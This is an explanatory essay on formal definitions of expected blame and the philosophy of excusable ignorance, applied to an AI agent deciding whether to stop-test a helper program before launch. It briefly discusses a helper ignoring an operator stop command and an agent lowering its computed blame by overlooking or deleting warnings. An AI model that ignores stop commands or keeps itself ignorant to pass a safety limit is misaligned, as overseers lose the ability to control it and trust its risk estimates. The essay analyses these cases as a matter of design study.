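# Whose Beliefs Should Count When an AI Computes Its Expected Blame?

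## What is expected blame, and why does it depend on someone's beliefs?

Expected blame is how blameworthy an action is for a bad outcome, calculated before the action from a probability distribution over what might happen. The idea comes from formal work on moral responsibility, in which computer scientists and philosophers have tried for about two decades to define blame precisely enough for a program to calculate it. Designers can use such a definition to restrain an AI system. They set a limit, and the system calculates the expected blame of each available action and avoids any action that exceeds the limit. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, suggests a roughly similar design, in which an AI system tries to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes.

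The calculation is ex ante, which means it judges an action from before it is taken, without knowing the outcome. A system that uses expected blame to choose an action must therefore work with probabilities, and these depend on who estimates them. A nervous engineer and a relaxed one may give the same program quite different chances of misbehaving. Designers who want an AI to avoid expected blame must then decide whose probabilities it should use. These could be the AI's own, those a reasonable agent would hold on the same evidence, or those that follow from a starting assumption the designers chose.

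Suppose a software agent wants to hand part of a job to a helper program. Human operators can send the helper a stop command, and the bad outcome is that the helper ignores it. The agent can launch the helper untested, or it can run a stop test first by starting the helper in an isolated environment, sending the command, and checking whether the helper halts. The blame for launching it untested depends on how likely an untested helper is to ignore the command. The agent, its designers, and a careful reader of the helper's documentation may each estimate that likelihood differently.

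### Causal models and epistemic states

The formal definitions of blame use causal models. A causal model describes part of the world with variables and equations that determine how some of the variables depend on others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire as an example. Three variables represent whether lightning strikes, whether an arsonist drops a match, and whether there is a fire, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the fire variable equals the larger of the other two. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, its value is the smaller of the two.

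These equations work in one direction, like assignments in a programming language. Changing the match from 1 to 0 can change the fire, but putting out the fire doesn't change the match. This makes causal models useful for questions of blame, which always involve comparing what an agent did with what it could have done. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had kept his match, we replace the equation for the match with the value 0, leave every other equation alone, and compute the result.

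Some variables, such as the weather or the arsonist's state of mind, get their values from outside the model. Once these background values are set, the equations determine everything else, including the result of each action the agent might take. A model together with a full set of background values is called a situation.

We need to consider only three situations for the helper program. It may have no fault and always obey the stop command. It may have a fault that the stop test would catch. This causes trouble only if the agent skips the test, because an agent that finds the fault repairs it before launch. Or it may have a fault that the test would miss, so the helper ignores the stop command however the agent launches it.

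An agent rarely knows for certain which situation it is in. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A doctor may be uncertain about the facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, and about how the world works, such as whether a drug harms people with high blood pressure. An agent's epistemic state covers both kinds. It is the set of situations that the agent considers possible, with a probability for each. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the software agent has a credence of 0.98 that the helper has no fault, 0.01 that it has a fault the test would catch, and 0.01 that it has a fault the test would miss. Those three situations and their probabilities are the agent's epistemic state regarding the helper.

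An epistemic state can be a poor guide because its probabilities are badly off or because its set of situations leaves out something that matters. Chockler and Halpern treat a doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects as the second kind of case. His set contains no situation in which the drug causes death, which has the same effect on the arithmetic as giving that possibility a probability of zero.

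### The degree of blameworthiness

The definition that fits expected blame best comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They compare the action that the agent takes, a, with another action that it could have taken, a′. For each of the two, one adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which that action leads to the bad outcome. The difference is

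δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

so δ measures how much likelier the action makes the outcome than the alternative would have done. The maximum is there to give zero, rather than a negative number, whenever the alternative is at least as likely to end badly. In the slightly simplified version of Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, the degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is then

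δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, and N is a number larger than any such cost. The fraction therefore reduces the blame when the alternative would have cost the agent more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the fraction because we do not usually blame Bob for a death he could have prevented only by giving up his own life.

An agent usually has several alternatives, and its degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the largest value any of them produces. This degree is always between 0 and 1.

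Because the definition concerns one outcome at a time, an agent can bear blame for some deaths and not others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine an agent standing at a lever. If he leaves it alone, six people die. If he pulls it, five of them die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If he does nothing, he bears no blame for the five deaths, since he could not prevent them. Leaving costs aside, his blame for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

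In the helper example, the untested launch ends badly in both situations where the helper has a fault, and the tested launch ends badly only where the test misses the fault. Subtracting the second probability of a bad outcome from the first gives the probability of a fault that the test would have caught. On the agent's own credences, this is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe blameworthiness in this sense as purely prospective, unlike causation, which depends on what actually happened. They cite experiments by Cushman in which people made a similar distinction. People judged how wrong an action was largely by what the agent believed and intended, but their judgments of how much punishment it deserved also depended on what the action caused. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect an autonomous agent that applies the definitions to its own choices to be concerned mostly with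 the prospective part. Given an epistemic state, the time needed to calculate blameworthiness grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions, so a machine that already has the probabilities should be able to do the calculation easily.

The effect of the probabilities is clearest when two agents do the same thing. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that votes on a bill needing four votes to pass. Five members vote no and the bill fails. Two of the five differ only in one belief: one thought each of her six colleagues was initially 60% likely to vote yes, and the other thought 40%. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blame of the whole group, then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each member a share according to what she adds to the groups she could join. The member who expected 60% has a degree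 of blameworthiness of about 0.073, and the one who expected 40% has about 0.125. The second bears about 70% more blame because she thought the bill was in greater danger and that the group could do more about it.

Pessimism can also reduce blame. If a member thought her colleagues would almost certainly vote no, social pressure would, in her view, have had little chance of saving the bill, and her blame would fall again. Friedenberg and Halpern's other example is more extreme. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman is nearly sure that ten others will overfish whatever he does, so on the original definition each one's blameworthiness is close to zero. The fish do die out, as the fishermen predicted, so it is hard to call their beliefs unreasonable. The problem comes from the number of agents, so substituting somebody else's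 credences would not have helped. Friedenberg and Halpern solve it by assessing the group.

### Whose probabilities go into the formula

The formula doesn't specify a probability distribution, so the person applying it has to choose one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the agent's own distribution is not always the right choice. Their first example is a driver who has had several bottles of beer and runs over a pedestrian. He may well have believed that an accident was unlikely. If the formula uses his credence, δ is close to zero and so is his blame, which they regard as clearly the wrong answer.

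Their second example is a doctor who honestly believes that a medication has no harmful side effects. He gives it to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The literature he had received contained a specific warning about such patients, but he was too lazy to read it. In this case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want to use the probabilities the doctor should have had from reading the literature. They write that their definition lets one "plug in whatever probability distribution we consider most appropriate".

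Friedenberg and Halpern take the same view. The epistemic state is usually assumed to be that of the agent being judged, but it can also be society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe, and the definition works the same way with either. In his earlier paper, Halpern calls the definition of blame "agnostic" about which to use.

These examples rest on intuition. They give good reason to think that an agent's actual credences are sometimes the wrong input, but they are less informative about what should replace them. For the doctor, the obvious candidate is the credence he would have had after reading the definite body of evidence within his reach. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner name no replacement for the driver. It could be the credence he would have had when sober, or the accident rate among people who have drunk as much as he had, and these could differ. Philosophers also disagree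 about whether an agent who honestly saw no risk deserves blame at all.

Chockler and Halpern faced the same choice in 2004, with a different measure of blame. They start with an agent's degree of responsibility, which depends on how close its action came to being decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5+1), or 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote on the winning side is decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of 1. This measure assumes that all the facts are known. To account for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it considers possible before it acts.

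Their best-known illustration is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and the marksmen do not know which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But before firing, each marksman assigned a probability of 1/10 to having the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also gives 1/10, which is the difference between the probability that the prisoner dies if a marksman fires with the rest (1) and the probability if he alone holds back (9/10).

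In this example, a marksman's degree of blame is his own probability that he has the live bullets. His blame is 0 if he is wrongly certain that he has blanks, even though his shot kills the prisoner, and 1 if he is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets, even though his shot does nothing. An agent that used its own credences to compute its expected blame could therefore keep it low either by acting carefully or by holding mistaken beliefs.

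Chockler and Halpern give their own example of a doctor, whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous to people with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know about the danger, so his degree of blame is 0 relative to his actual epistemic state. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the epistemic state he would have had after doing so, his blame is quite high. Chockler and Halpern remark that the lawyer's job is to convince the court that this is the right epistemic state to use.

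The lawyer argues that the doctor should have known what the medical literature already contained, and that he should also have collected a new fact by measuring the patient's blood pressure. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, since a doctor could always run one more test. For an AI, the first claim means that it should make proper use of the information it has been given. The second means that it has a duty to investigate, and in the helper example the investigation, the stop test, is itself one of the two actions the agent is choosing between.

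Chockler and Halpern also mention a third epistemic state, the agent's state after the event. A doctor whose patient has just died will think it more likely that the drug can kill, so her degree of blame relative to her new beliefs will be higher. They note that different legal theories have treated all three states as relevant: the one the agent had before acting, the one it should have had, and the one it had afterwards.

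Halpern's later paper recommends using the prior, the probabilities someone held before taking new evidence into account, to decide whether to act, and the posterior, the probabilities held afterwards, to judge what they have done. In his example, Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle that Billy may also be aiming at. She considers four situations equally likely. In one, the bottle is already broken and she has no responsibility for it. In another, the two rocks will hit together and her degree of responsibility is 1/2. In the other two, her throw alone breaks the bottle and her degree of responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame before throwing is the average, 5/8. Once she has watched what happens, she knows which situation she was in, and her degree of blame becomes her degree of responsibility there, which is 0, 1/2 or 1.

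Expected blame is a tool for deciding, so it should not be calculated from beliefs held after the event. An AI doesn't have those beliefs when it acts, and a measure that used them would partly reward good luck. We still have to choose between what the AI believes when it acts and what it should believe.

### Definitions that build in an answer

Beckers does choose whose beliefs count, since his formal definition uses the agent's subjective probabilities before it acts. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and the agent also fails an epistemic test. It fails the test if, by its own probabilities, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

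Beckers arrives at this test through an example about a bomb. An assassin can throw a switch that makes an explosion certain. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will throw another switch, which would also set off the bomb. If the assassin throws his switch, the probability that he causes the explosion is 0.4. If he leaves it alone, the probability that he causes the explosion by doing so is 0.6, on the technical definitions of causation that Beckers considers. Braham and van Hees had earlier proposed that agents should minimise the probability of causing the outcome, which implies that the assassin did nothing wrong by throwing the switch. Beckers finds this hard to believe, because the assassin knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. The example is a good argument for basing expected blame on the probability of the outcome, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do.

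Beckers disagrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about agents who are certain that the outcome will happen anyway. If two assassins each believe that the other is sure to shoot, neither thinks he is making the victim's death more likely, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives both a blameworthiness of zero. Beckers considers this unacceptable, which is why he includes causation as the second part of his test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result. In an example they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if the poisoning doesn't go ahead. If the distribution gives Black's success a probability of 1, Jones has a blameworthiness of zero for the death, although he intends to kill. They answer that nobody could reasonably be so certain. That reply works only if the formula uses reasonable credences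 rather than whatever Jones happens to believe.

Beckers's informal and formal versions of the epistemic condition are also in some tension. The informal version requires that the agent "should have been able to foresee" the outcome, while the formal definition uses what the agent does foresee. The careless doctor meets the informal condition but not the formal one, because he gives the fatal side effect no probability. The drunk driver counts as responsible under the formal definition if he admits even a small chance that his driving will cause an accident, since staying at home would have lowered that chance. But Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, and the driver's would be small because his credence was. The agents in Beckers's examples mostly have expectations that he describes as reasonable, so the two versions seldom lead to different verdicts.

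Blame can also be defined without probabilities. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, use knowledge instead. They define an agent as blamable for an outcome if the outcome happens and the agent knew beforehand how to prevent it. The agent knows how if it has an action that would prevent the outcome in every starting state it cannot tell apart from the real one.

They give the example of a self-driving truck whose brakes fail as it approaches an intersection. The driver of a car on the other road can avoid a collision either by speeding up or by slowing down, depending on how fast the truck is going, but she does not know its exact speed. She slows down, and the vehicles collide. Speeding up would have saved her, but she did not know that, so she is not blamable. If the car instead drives itself and receives a radio signal with the truck's exact speed, it can work out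 that it should speed up. The car is then blamable if it slows down and the vehicles collide.

This definition works well when an agent can know for certain how to avoid the harm, but it is less useful for the helper program. The stop test leaves a 0.01 risk, so neither way of launching the helper rules out the bad outcome. If those are the only two actions, the agent never knows how to prevent the outcome and is never blamable, even if it thinks an untested helper is more likely than not to ignore the stop command. If the agent can also decline to launch the helper, it always knows how to prevent the outcome and is blamable for every failure, including one that follows a careful test. The definition treats careful and careless launches alike in both cases, but a limit on expected blame needs to distinguish them.

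Moving from probability to knowledge does not settle whose perspective counts either. Naumov and Tao's model includes a relation that specifies which starting states an agent can tell apart, and the modeller has to supply it. Modellers could disagree about a self-driving car that receives the truck's signal but fails to process it. One might say that the car can distinguish a fast truck from a slow one, because the information has arrived. Another might say that it cannot, because nothing in the car has used the signal. This is the same disagreement as the one between the lawyer and the doctor.

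### Three standards applied to the helper program

A designer who uses probabilities has three main options. Under the subjective standard, the AI computes expected blame from its actual credences. Under the reasonable-agent standard, it uses the credences a reasonable agent would hold given the AI's evidence, much as courts in negligence cases ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Under the designer-fixed standard, it uses a prior chosen by the designers, who also decide whether the system updates that prior on evidence.

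Now suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the software agent may act only if its expected blame is below 0.05. The stop test takes little time, so the cost factor in the formula is about 1. After the test, there is still a 0.01 risk that the helper will ignore a stop command. The agent's own credence that an untested helper would ignore the command is 0.02. The agent's context, which is the text available to it while it works, includes the helper's release notes. These describe problems that would lead a careful reader to a credence of 0.20, but the agent has not weighed them. The designers, who have seen many helpers misbehave, chose a prior of 0.40 and have not updated it.

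| Standard | Credence that an untested helper ignores the stop command | Expected blame of launching untested | May the agent launch untested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.02 | 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 | Yes |
| Reasonable-agent | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 | No |
| Designer-fixed | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39 | No |

The action, the alternative, the formula and the limit are the same in every row. Only the subjective standard permits the untested launch, and it does so because the agent has overlooked something. If the agent took the release notes into account as a careful reader would, its credence would rise to 0.20, and the subjective standard would forbid the launch too. The agent is much like the doctor who hasn't read the literature, except that the release notes are already in the agent's context.

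The verdict changes at a credence of 0.06, where expected blame reaches the limit of 0.05. The reasonable-agent and designer-fixed credences are well above 0.06, so the result does not depend on their exact values. The calculation assumes that the test leaves a 0.01 risk whatever the starting credence. It may be more realistic to assume that the test misses a constant share of faults, which is one half on the agent's own numbers. If that share is one half under every standard, expected blame is 0.01 under the subjective standard and 0.10 and 0.20 under the other two, so the subjective standard is still the only one that lets the agent skip the test.

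The agent's belief about the test matters as much as its belief about the helper. Suppose the agent believed that an untested helper would ignore the stop command with probability 0.20, but also believed, wrongly, that the test would catch none of the faults. Launching with or without the test would then look equally risky to the agent, so δ would be zero and the subjective standard would permit the untested launch, even though the agent considered the danger fairly high.

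Launching after a test has an expected blame of zero under all three standards in the table, because the only alternative is riskier. All three therefore allow the agent to use the helper, and they differ only on whether it must test the helper first.

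## Can an agent be blamed for a risk it did not believe in?

If the software agent launches the helper untested, its blame could reflect the 0.02 risk it believed in or the 0.20 risk it overlooked in the release notes. Choosing between them raises the old philosophical question of when ignorance excuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that an agent can be blamed only if it had enough control over the action and was suitably aware of what it was doing. Until about twenty years ago, most philosophers thought the awareness condition was the easy one.

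In *The Epistemic Condition*, Miller describes a bookkeeper named Tamias whose employer secretly traffics people. In one version, nothing in the books hints at this. In another, Tamias notices suspicious entries, wonders whether the company is smuggling something, and pushes the thought away. He is ignorant of the trafficking in both versions, but he seems to be to blame only in the second. Consistent with these verdicts, most theorists accept that an agent who is not to blame for its ignorance is not to blame for the wrong it does out of that ignorance. They disagree about when an agent is to blame for its ignorance.

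Tamias is ignorant of a fact. Much of the literature concerns people who know all the facts but fail to see that an action is wrong, as many slave owners did. The software agent's mistake is about a fact, so the arguments about factual ignorance matter most here.

### Wrong actions and blameworthy agents

Whether an action was wrong is a separate question from whether the agent deserves blame for it. Frank Jackson's *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991) describes a doctor treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which.

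Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90, and death −1,000, and that B is in fact the cure. Suppose also that a second doctor has misread a label and is 99.9% sure that B is the cure.

| Point of view | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | 90 | 100 | −1,000 |
| On the evidence | 90 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450 | −450 |
| By the second doctor's own lights | 90 | 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9 | −998.9 |

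Jackson's doctor should give drug A, even though she knows that A is not the best drug. If she chose B by tossing a coin and it cured the patient, she would have done what was in fact best, but we would still blame her for recklessness. So blame does not depend on whether an act was in fact best.

The second doctor is harder to judge because she believes B is the best drug, although the evidence makes it a terrible choice. If we take death as the bad outcome, compare B with A, and ignore costs, the blameworthiness formula gives her a degree of 0.5 on the evidence and 0.001 on her own credences. We can say she acted wrongly given the evidence and still ask whether she is to blame. Jackson's original case cannot settle that question, because the doctor in it has beliefs that match her evidence.

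### Ignorance that traces back to a knowing wrong

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance excuses an agent unless it results from an earlier wrong that the agent committed knowingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument with an example. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses what he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John did not know what the button did, so he is to blame for her injury only if he is to blame for not knowing.

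Nobody can simply decide what to believe, so if John is to blame for not knowing, it must be because of something he did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away the operating booklet unread. Holly Smith, who wrote the classic paper on the subject, called this a benighting act. But if John did not realise that he ought to read the booklet, he is to blame for discarding it only if that ignorance was his fault too, and we have to look for a still earlier act. The search can end only at an akratic act, which is something John did while consciously believing that, all things considered, he should not do it.

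If this is right, people are to blame much less often than we think. Zimmerman and Neil Levy argue that clear cases of akratic benighting acts are rare. Rosen argues that we can hardly ever identify one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that he thinks akrasia is hard to tell apart from ordinary weakness, in which a person loses confidence in her judgment at the last moment and persuades herself that the tempting option is just as reasonable.

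On this tracing view, the software agent is excused for the launch unless it at some point judged that it ought to weigh the release notes and then did not. If it read the notes without making that judgment, the view supports using its own credence of 0.02.

Critics have mostly attacked the requirement that the agent consciously believe it is doing wrong. Zimmerman defends the requirement by arguing that a belief the agent does not have in mind plays no part in its reasons for acting. Rik Peels replies that standing beliefs, which an agent already holds and could bring to mind, often play a part. Someone may go to the park because she consciously wants a break, but also because of her standing belief that it is a pleasant place. If standing beliefs count, many more wrongdoers believed they were doing wrong. Counting them does not obviously make the software agent blameworthy, though, because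 it never formed a belief about what the notes imply.

A different criticism is more relevant to expected blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that an agent can be blameworthy for acting when it merely recognises that its action might well be wrong. Ayars (2021), in *Blaming for Unreasonableness*, takes a related point from Elizabeth Harman. If you think a substance is equally likely to be poison or sugar, you do not know that it is poison, but this does not excuse serving it to someone. The tracing argument is about agents who either believe something or do not, whereas the software agent has a degree of belief. It is aware of a 0.02 risk and can be held responsible for that much without any tracing. The dispute is about the other 0.18, which it failed to see.

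Tracing also needs a link between the earlier act and the later ignorance, and its defenders usually require that the ignorance was a reasonably foreseeable result of the act. Manuel Vargas's example of "Jeff the Jerk" challenges this requirement. As a teenager looking for social status, Jeff behaved in ways that slowly made him insensitive, and as an adult he is rude to someone without noticing. Teenage Jeff could hardly have foreseen that particular occasion. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini answer that he only had to be able to foresee that he would behave insensitively at some point. Miller argues instead that the requirement is too weak. If innocent ignorance excuses, it should also excuse someone who innocently failed to foresee what was foreseeable, so tracing theorists ought to require actual foresight. They must then either accept a standard of reasonable foresight, although their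 theory was meant to base blame on what the agent actually believed, or accept that blame is even rarer than Zimmerman thought.

### The capacity to know better

George Sher, Randolph Clarke and William FitzPatrick hold that an agent can be to blame if it should have known better and was able to. In Sher's best-known case, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. The pick-up usually takes a few minutes, but this time she has to deal with a long dispute about her children's punishment. She forgets the dog for several hours and finds it unconscious. She bears the dog no ill will and had no particular reason to set a reminder beforehand, but most people still think she is to blame. According to Sher, she is to blame because she had the ability and the opportunity to remember the dog and did not.

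FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, a businessman who ruins people but believes his methods are merely aggressive. FitzPatrick agrees with Zimmerman and Rosen that Mr Potter is to blame only if his ignorance is his own fault. But he thinks the ignorance can be Mr Potter's fault even if he never knowingly did wrong, if he had fair opportunities to learn better and missed them through vices such as arrogance or laziness.

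In Chockler and Halpern's example, the lawyer made two demands of the doctor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls norms of awareness and duties of inquiry. Sher and Clarke rely only on norms of awareness, which are enough to replace 0.02 with 0.20. A duty to run the stop test would need a separate argument.

Levy objects that we can reasonably expect an agent to do only what it could decide to do by reasoning from its own point of view. Mr Potter sees his critics as irrelevant, so he has no reason, from his point of view, to listen to them, and would do so only by luck. This objection is serious in Mr Potter's case but weaker in the software agent's. An agent whose designers have told it to keep its expected blame below 0.05 already has a reason, without changing its values, to examine whatever is relevant to the helper's reliability.

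Another worry is that becoming aware of something is not an action. Alessandra cannot decide to remember the dog, because deciding would already involve remembering it. Capacity theorists disagree about how to answer this. Sher gives up the requirement that people control what they are responsible for. Clarke uses norms of awareness only to judge whether a lapse is faulty. Samuel Murray argues that people have a capacity for vigilance that gives them control over what they notice.

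Ayars narrows the view to failures of reasoning. Her main example is Marie, an experienced engineer who has to decide whether to close a bridge during a stress test. The evidence clearly shows that she should, and she always closes bridges when she thinks a test is too risky. This time she underestimates the risk, perhaps because disasters come less easily to mind on a sunny day. The bridge collapses and kills a pedestrian. Ayars thinks Marie is to blame because she had the capacity to respond to her reasons for belief and failed to. Ayars is less sure whether people are to blame when they forget or fail to notice something.

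Of these people, Marie is most like the software agent, because both have the evidence in front of them and draw the wrong conclusion. If the release notes had dropped out of the agent's context before it made the decision, its mistake would be more like Alessandra's, and Ayars's argument would not obviously apply.

### The quality of the agent's will

A third group of philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, Harman and Matthew Talbert, develop an idea of P. F. Strawson's. They think we blame people for the lack of concern for others that their actions show. Innocent ignorance excuses because an agent who did not know about a harm usually shows no indifference to it, but ignorance that comes from indifference does not excuse. Miller points out that this explains both verdicts about Tamias without looking for an earlier wrong. The Tamias who ignores the suspicious entries does not care enough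 about what they might mean.

FitzPatrick and Levy object that the view can be too harsh. Talbert accepts that someone may be to blame for a cruel act even if he could not reasonably have come to see anything wrong with it, and his critics reply that nobody deserves blame for failing to do what we could not have expected of him. Ayars thinks the view is too lenient, since it excuses Marie, whose concern for safety is beyond reproach. Angela Smith might answer that failing to notice something can itself show a lack of concern, as when a person forgets a friend's birthday. But Ayars designed the case to rule this out, so the question is whether we still blame Marie once we are convinced that she cared. Some of our reaction may come from her job, since we expect the engineer in charge to answer for a collapse however much she cared about safety.

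The quality-of-will view is the hardest of the three to apply to software, because the blameworthiness formula has no term for concern. The nearest equivalent might be how much effort an agent puts into checking a risk. An agent that checked no more carefully when lives were at stake than when a file might be lost would be behaving indifferently, whatever its inner workings.

The three views give these results for three versions of the helper example:

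| What happened | Tracing view | Capacity view | Quality-of-will view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes contained no warning | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| The agent overlooked a warning through an honest error of reasoning | Excused | To blame | Excused |
| The agent noticed the start of a warning, judged that it should read on, and stopped | To blame | To blame | To blame |

In the last row, the agent's credence could still be 0.02, and the subjective standard would then permit the launch. All three groups of philosophers would object. Even Zimmerman and Rosen, who excuse more ignorance than the others, do not excuse an agent that knowingly kept itself ignorant. Their argument therefore supports using the agent's own credences only when the agent is not to blame for holding them.

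### A logic of excusable ignorance

*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) expresses part of this debate in a formal logic. It starts from Peels's distinction between several ways of being ignorant of a truth. A person may believe it is false, suspend judgment about it, or never have considered it. Peels holds that disbelief and never having considered the truth can excuse a person fully, but that suspended judgment can do so only in part.

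His example is a father who gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. If the father had no indication that it was poisoned, he is not to blame. Suppose instead that he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he sees that the bar is open. He remembers that the family often leaves bars open, and he gives it to her anyway. He still does not know that the chocolate is poisoned, so he is less to blame than a man who knew, but he has acted recklessly.

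The logic represents what an agent takes seriously as a set of possible worlds. In each world a statement may be true, false or neither, and "neither" stands for a matter that the agent is not considering. Kubyshkina and colleagues then define excusable ignorance as follows:

I*p* holds in world *w* if *p* is true in *w* and false in every other world the agent considers possible from *w*.

Let *p* be "the chocolate might be poisoned". In the innocent version, *p* is true, but the father considers no world in which it is true, so he is excusably ignorant of *p* (written I*p*). The news broadcast works as an announcement of *p*. It adds a world to those he considers, in which *p* is true and so is every other truth of which he was not already excusably ignorant. I*p* then no longer holds, and he loses his full excuse.

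Kubyshkina and colleagues conclude that the father would be blameworthy for handing over the chocolate even if the news report were false, as long as he had no reason to reject it, because he would have to take it into account. He may ignore the report only if it contradicts a fact of which he is not excusably ignorant.

This gives a precise account of how a warning can remove an excuse, but it helps little in choosing between 0.02 and 0.20. An agent with a credence of 0.02 already considers the bad outcome possible, so it has no full excuse, and the logic has no degrees for measuring a partial one. The definition also has no condition on how the agent came to overlook a possibility, so it would classify the ignorance of the doctor who did not read the warnings as excusable if he gave the danger no thought. Finally, an agent in the logic takes account of every announcement consistent with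 what it knows, so a modeller would have to decide whether the release notes count as announced when they enter the agent's context or only once the agent has weighed them.

### Which premises apply to an AI

Much of the case for excusing ignorant people rests on fairness. Rosen says it is unfair to blame someone who innocently believes there is no compelling moral reason against what he is doing. But when a software agent's expected blame is too high, nobody resents or punishes the agent, and having to run a stop test first does it no injustice. Its designers are therefore free to choose a strict measure if that makes the agent safer. Fairness would matter again if blame could harm the AI, or if someone used the same number to decide which people should pay for an accident.

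Levy's point about ability still applies in practice, because an agent cannot act on a probability that neither it nor anything connected to it can calculate. If designers want the agent to act on a probability of 0.20, some part of the system has to calculate it from the notes.

The other premise of the tracing argument is that people cannot choose their beliefs. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) argue that this may be less true of AI. They use "belief" broadly, for any state that disposes a system to reason and act as if something were true. They discuss two common excuses for people's bad beliefs: little voluntary control over what they believe, and limited reasoning and memory. An AI may be able to delete information from its memory, which people cannot do at will. It can also process and remember more information than people can, and avoid some common errors of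 reasoning. If responsibility for beliefs increases with these abilities, an AI could one day bear more of it than a person does.

Ma and Valton say this is mostly about future systems. They assign responsibility for present-day AI's beliefs to the people who design or deploy it, because the AI lacks the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. They also acknowledge that current systems take shortcuts to save computing time, much as people do.

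Their example of deletion shows only that an agent can control what evidence it keeps, which is different from being able to believe whatever it likes about the evidence that remains. Erasing a warning would be a benighting act in Smith's sense. Such control therefore makes more of an AI's ignorance traceable to something it did, but it doesn't affect the case in which the AI reads the notes honestly and gets them wrong.

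On the capacity view, it is enough that the software agent has the capacity and a fair opportunity to know better. Rereading the release notes takes little effort, so it has a fair opportunity. Whether it has the capacity depends on whether a second reading would help. Ayars imagines Marie rechecking her estimate and making the same mistake each time, and a language model could do the same.

### How people judge ignorant agents

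Experiments on ordinary judgments are relevant to designers who want an AI's expected blame to resemble the blame that people would assign, although such experiments cannot show which view is correct. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read one version of a story in which Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and either a dry season led to serious illness or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants rated wrongness and blame on scales from 1 to 7.

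Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' ratings far more than any other factor. Stuart and Kneer report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Knowledge had an effect of 0.219 on blame and 0.189 on wrongness. The type of agent had an effect of 0.038 on blame and no significant effect on wrongness, and the outcome had almost no effect on blame overall. Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human. They did not switch to the more cautious statement that it "had information" when the researchers offered that option.

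Oddly, when harm occurred, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may lead people to look for a human who is really responsible. This finding needs replication, because each of the twelve groups had about 43 participants and the comparison between the two robots that knew had a p-value of 0.047.

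The main result, that people excused agents that did not know, may be weaker evidence for the subjective standard than it seems. The story says only that "Jarvis does not know this", and gives no sign that he had ignored a warning or could easily have found out. Participants probably pictured something close to innocent ignorance, which all three views excuse.

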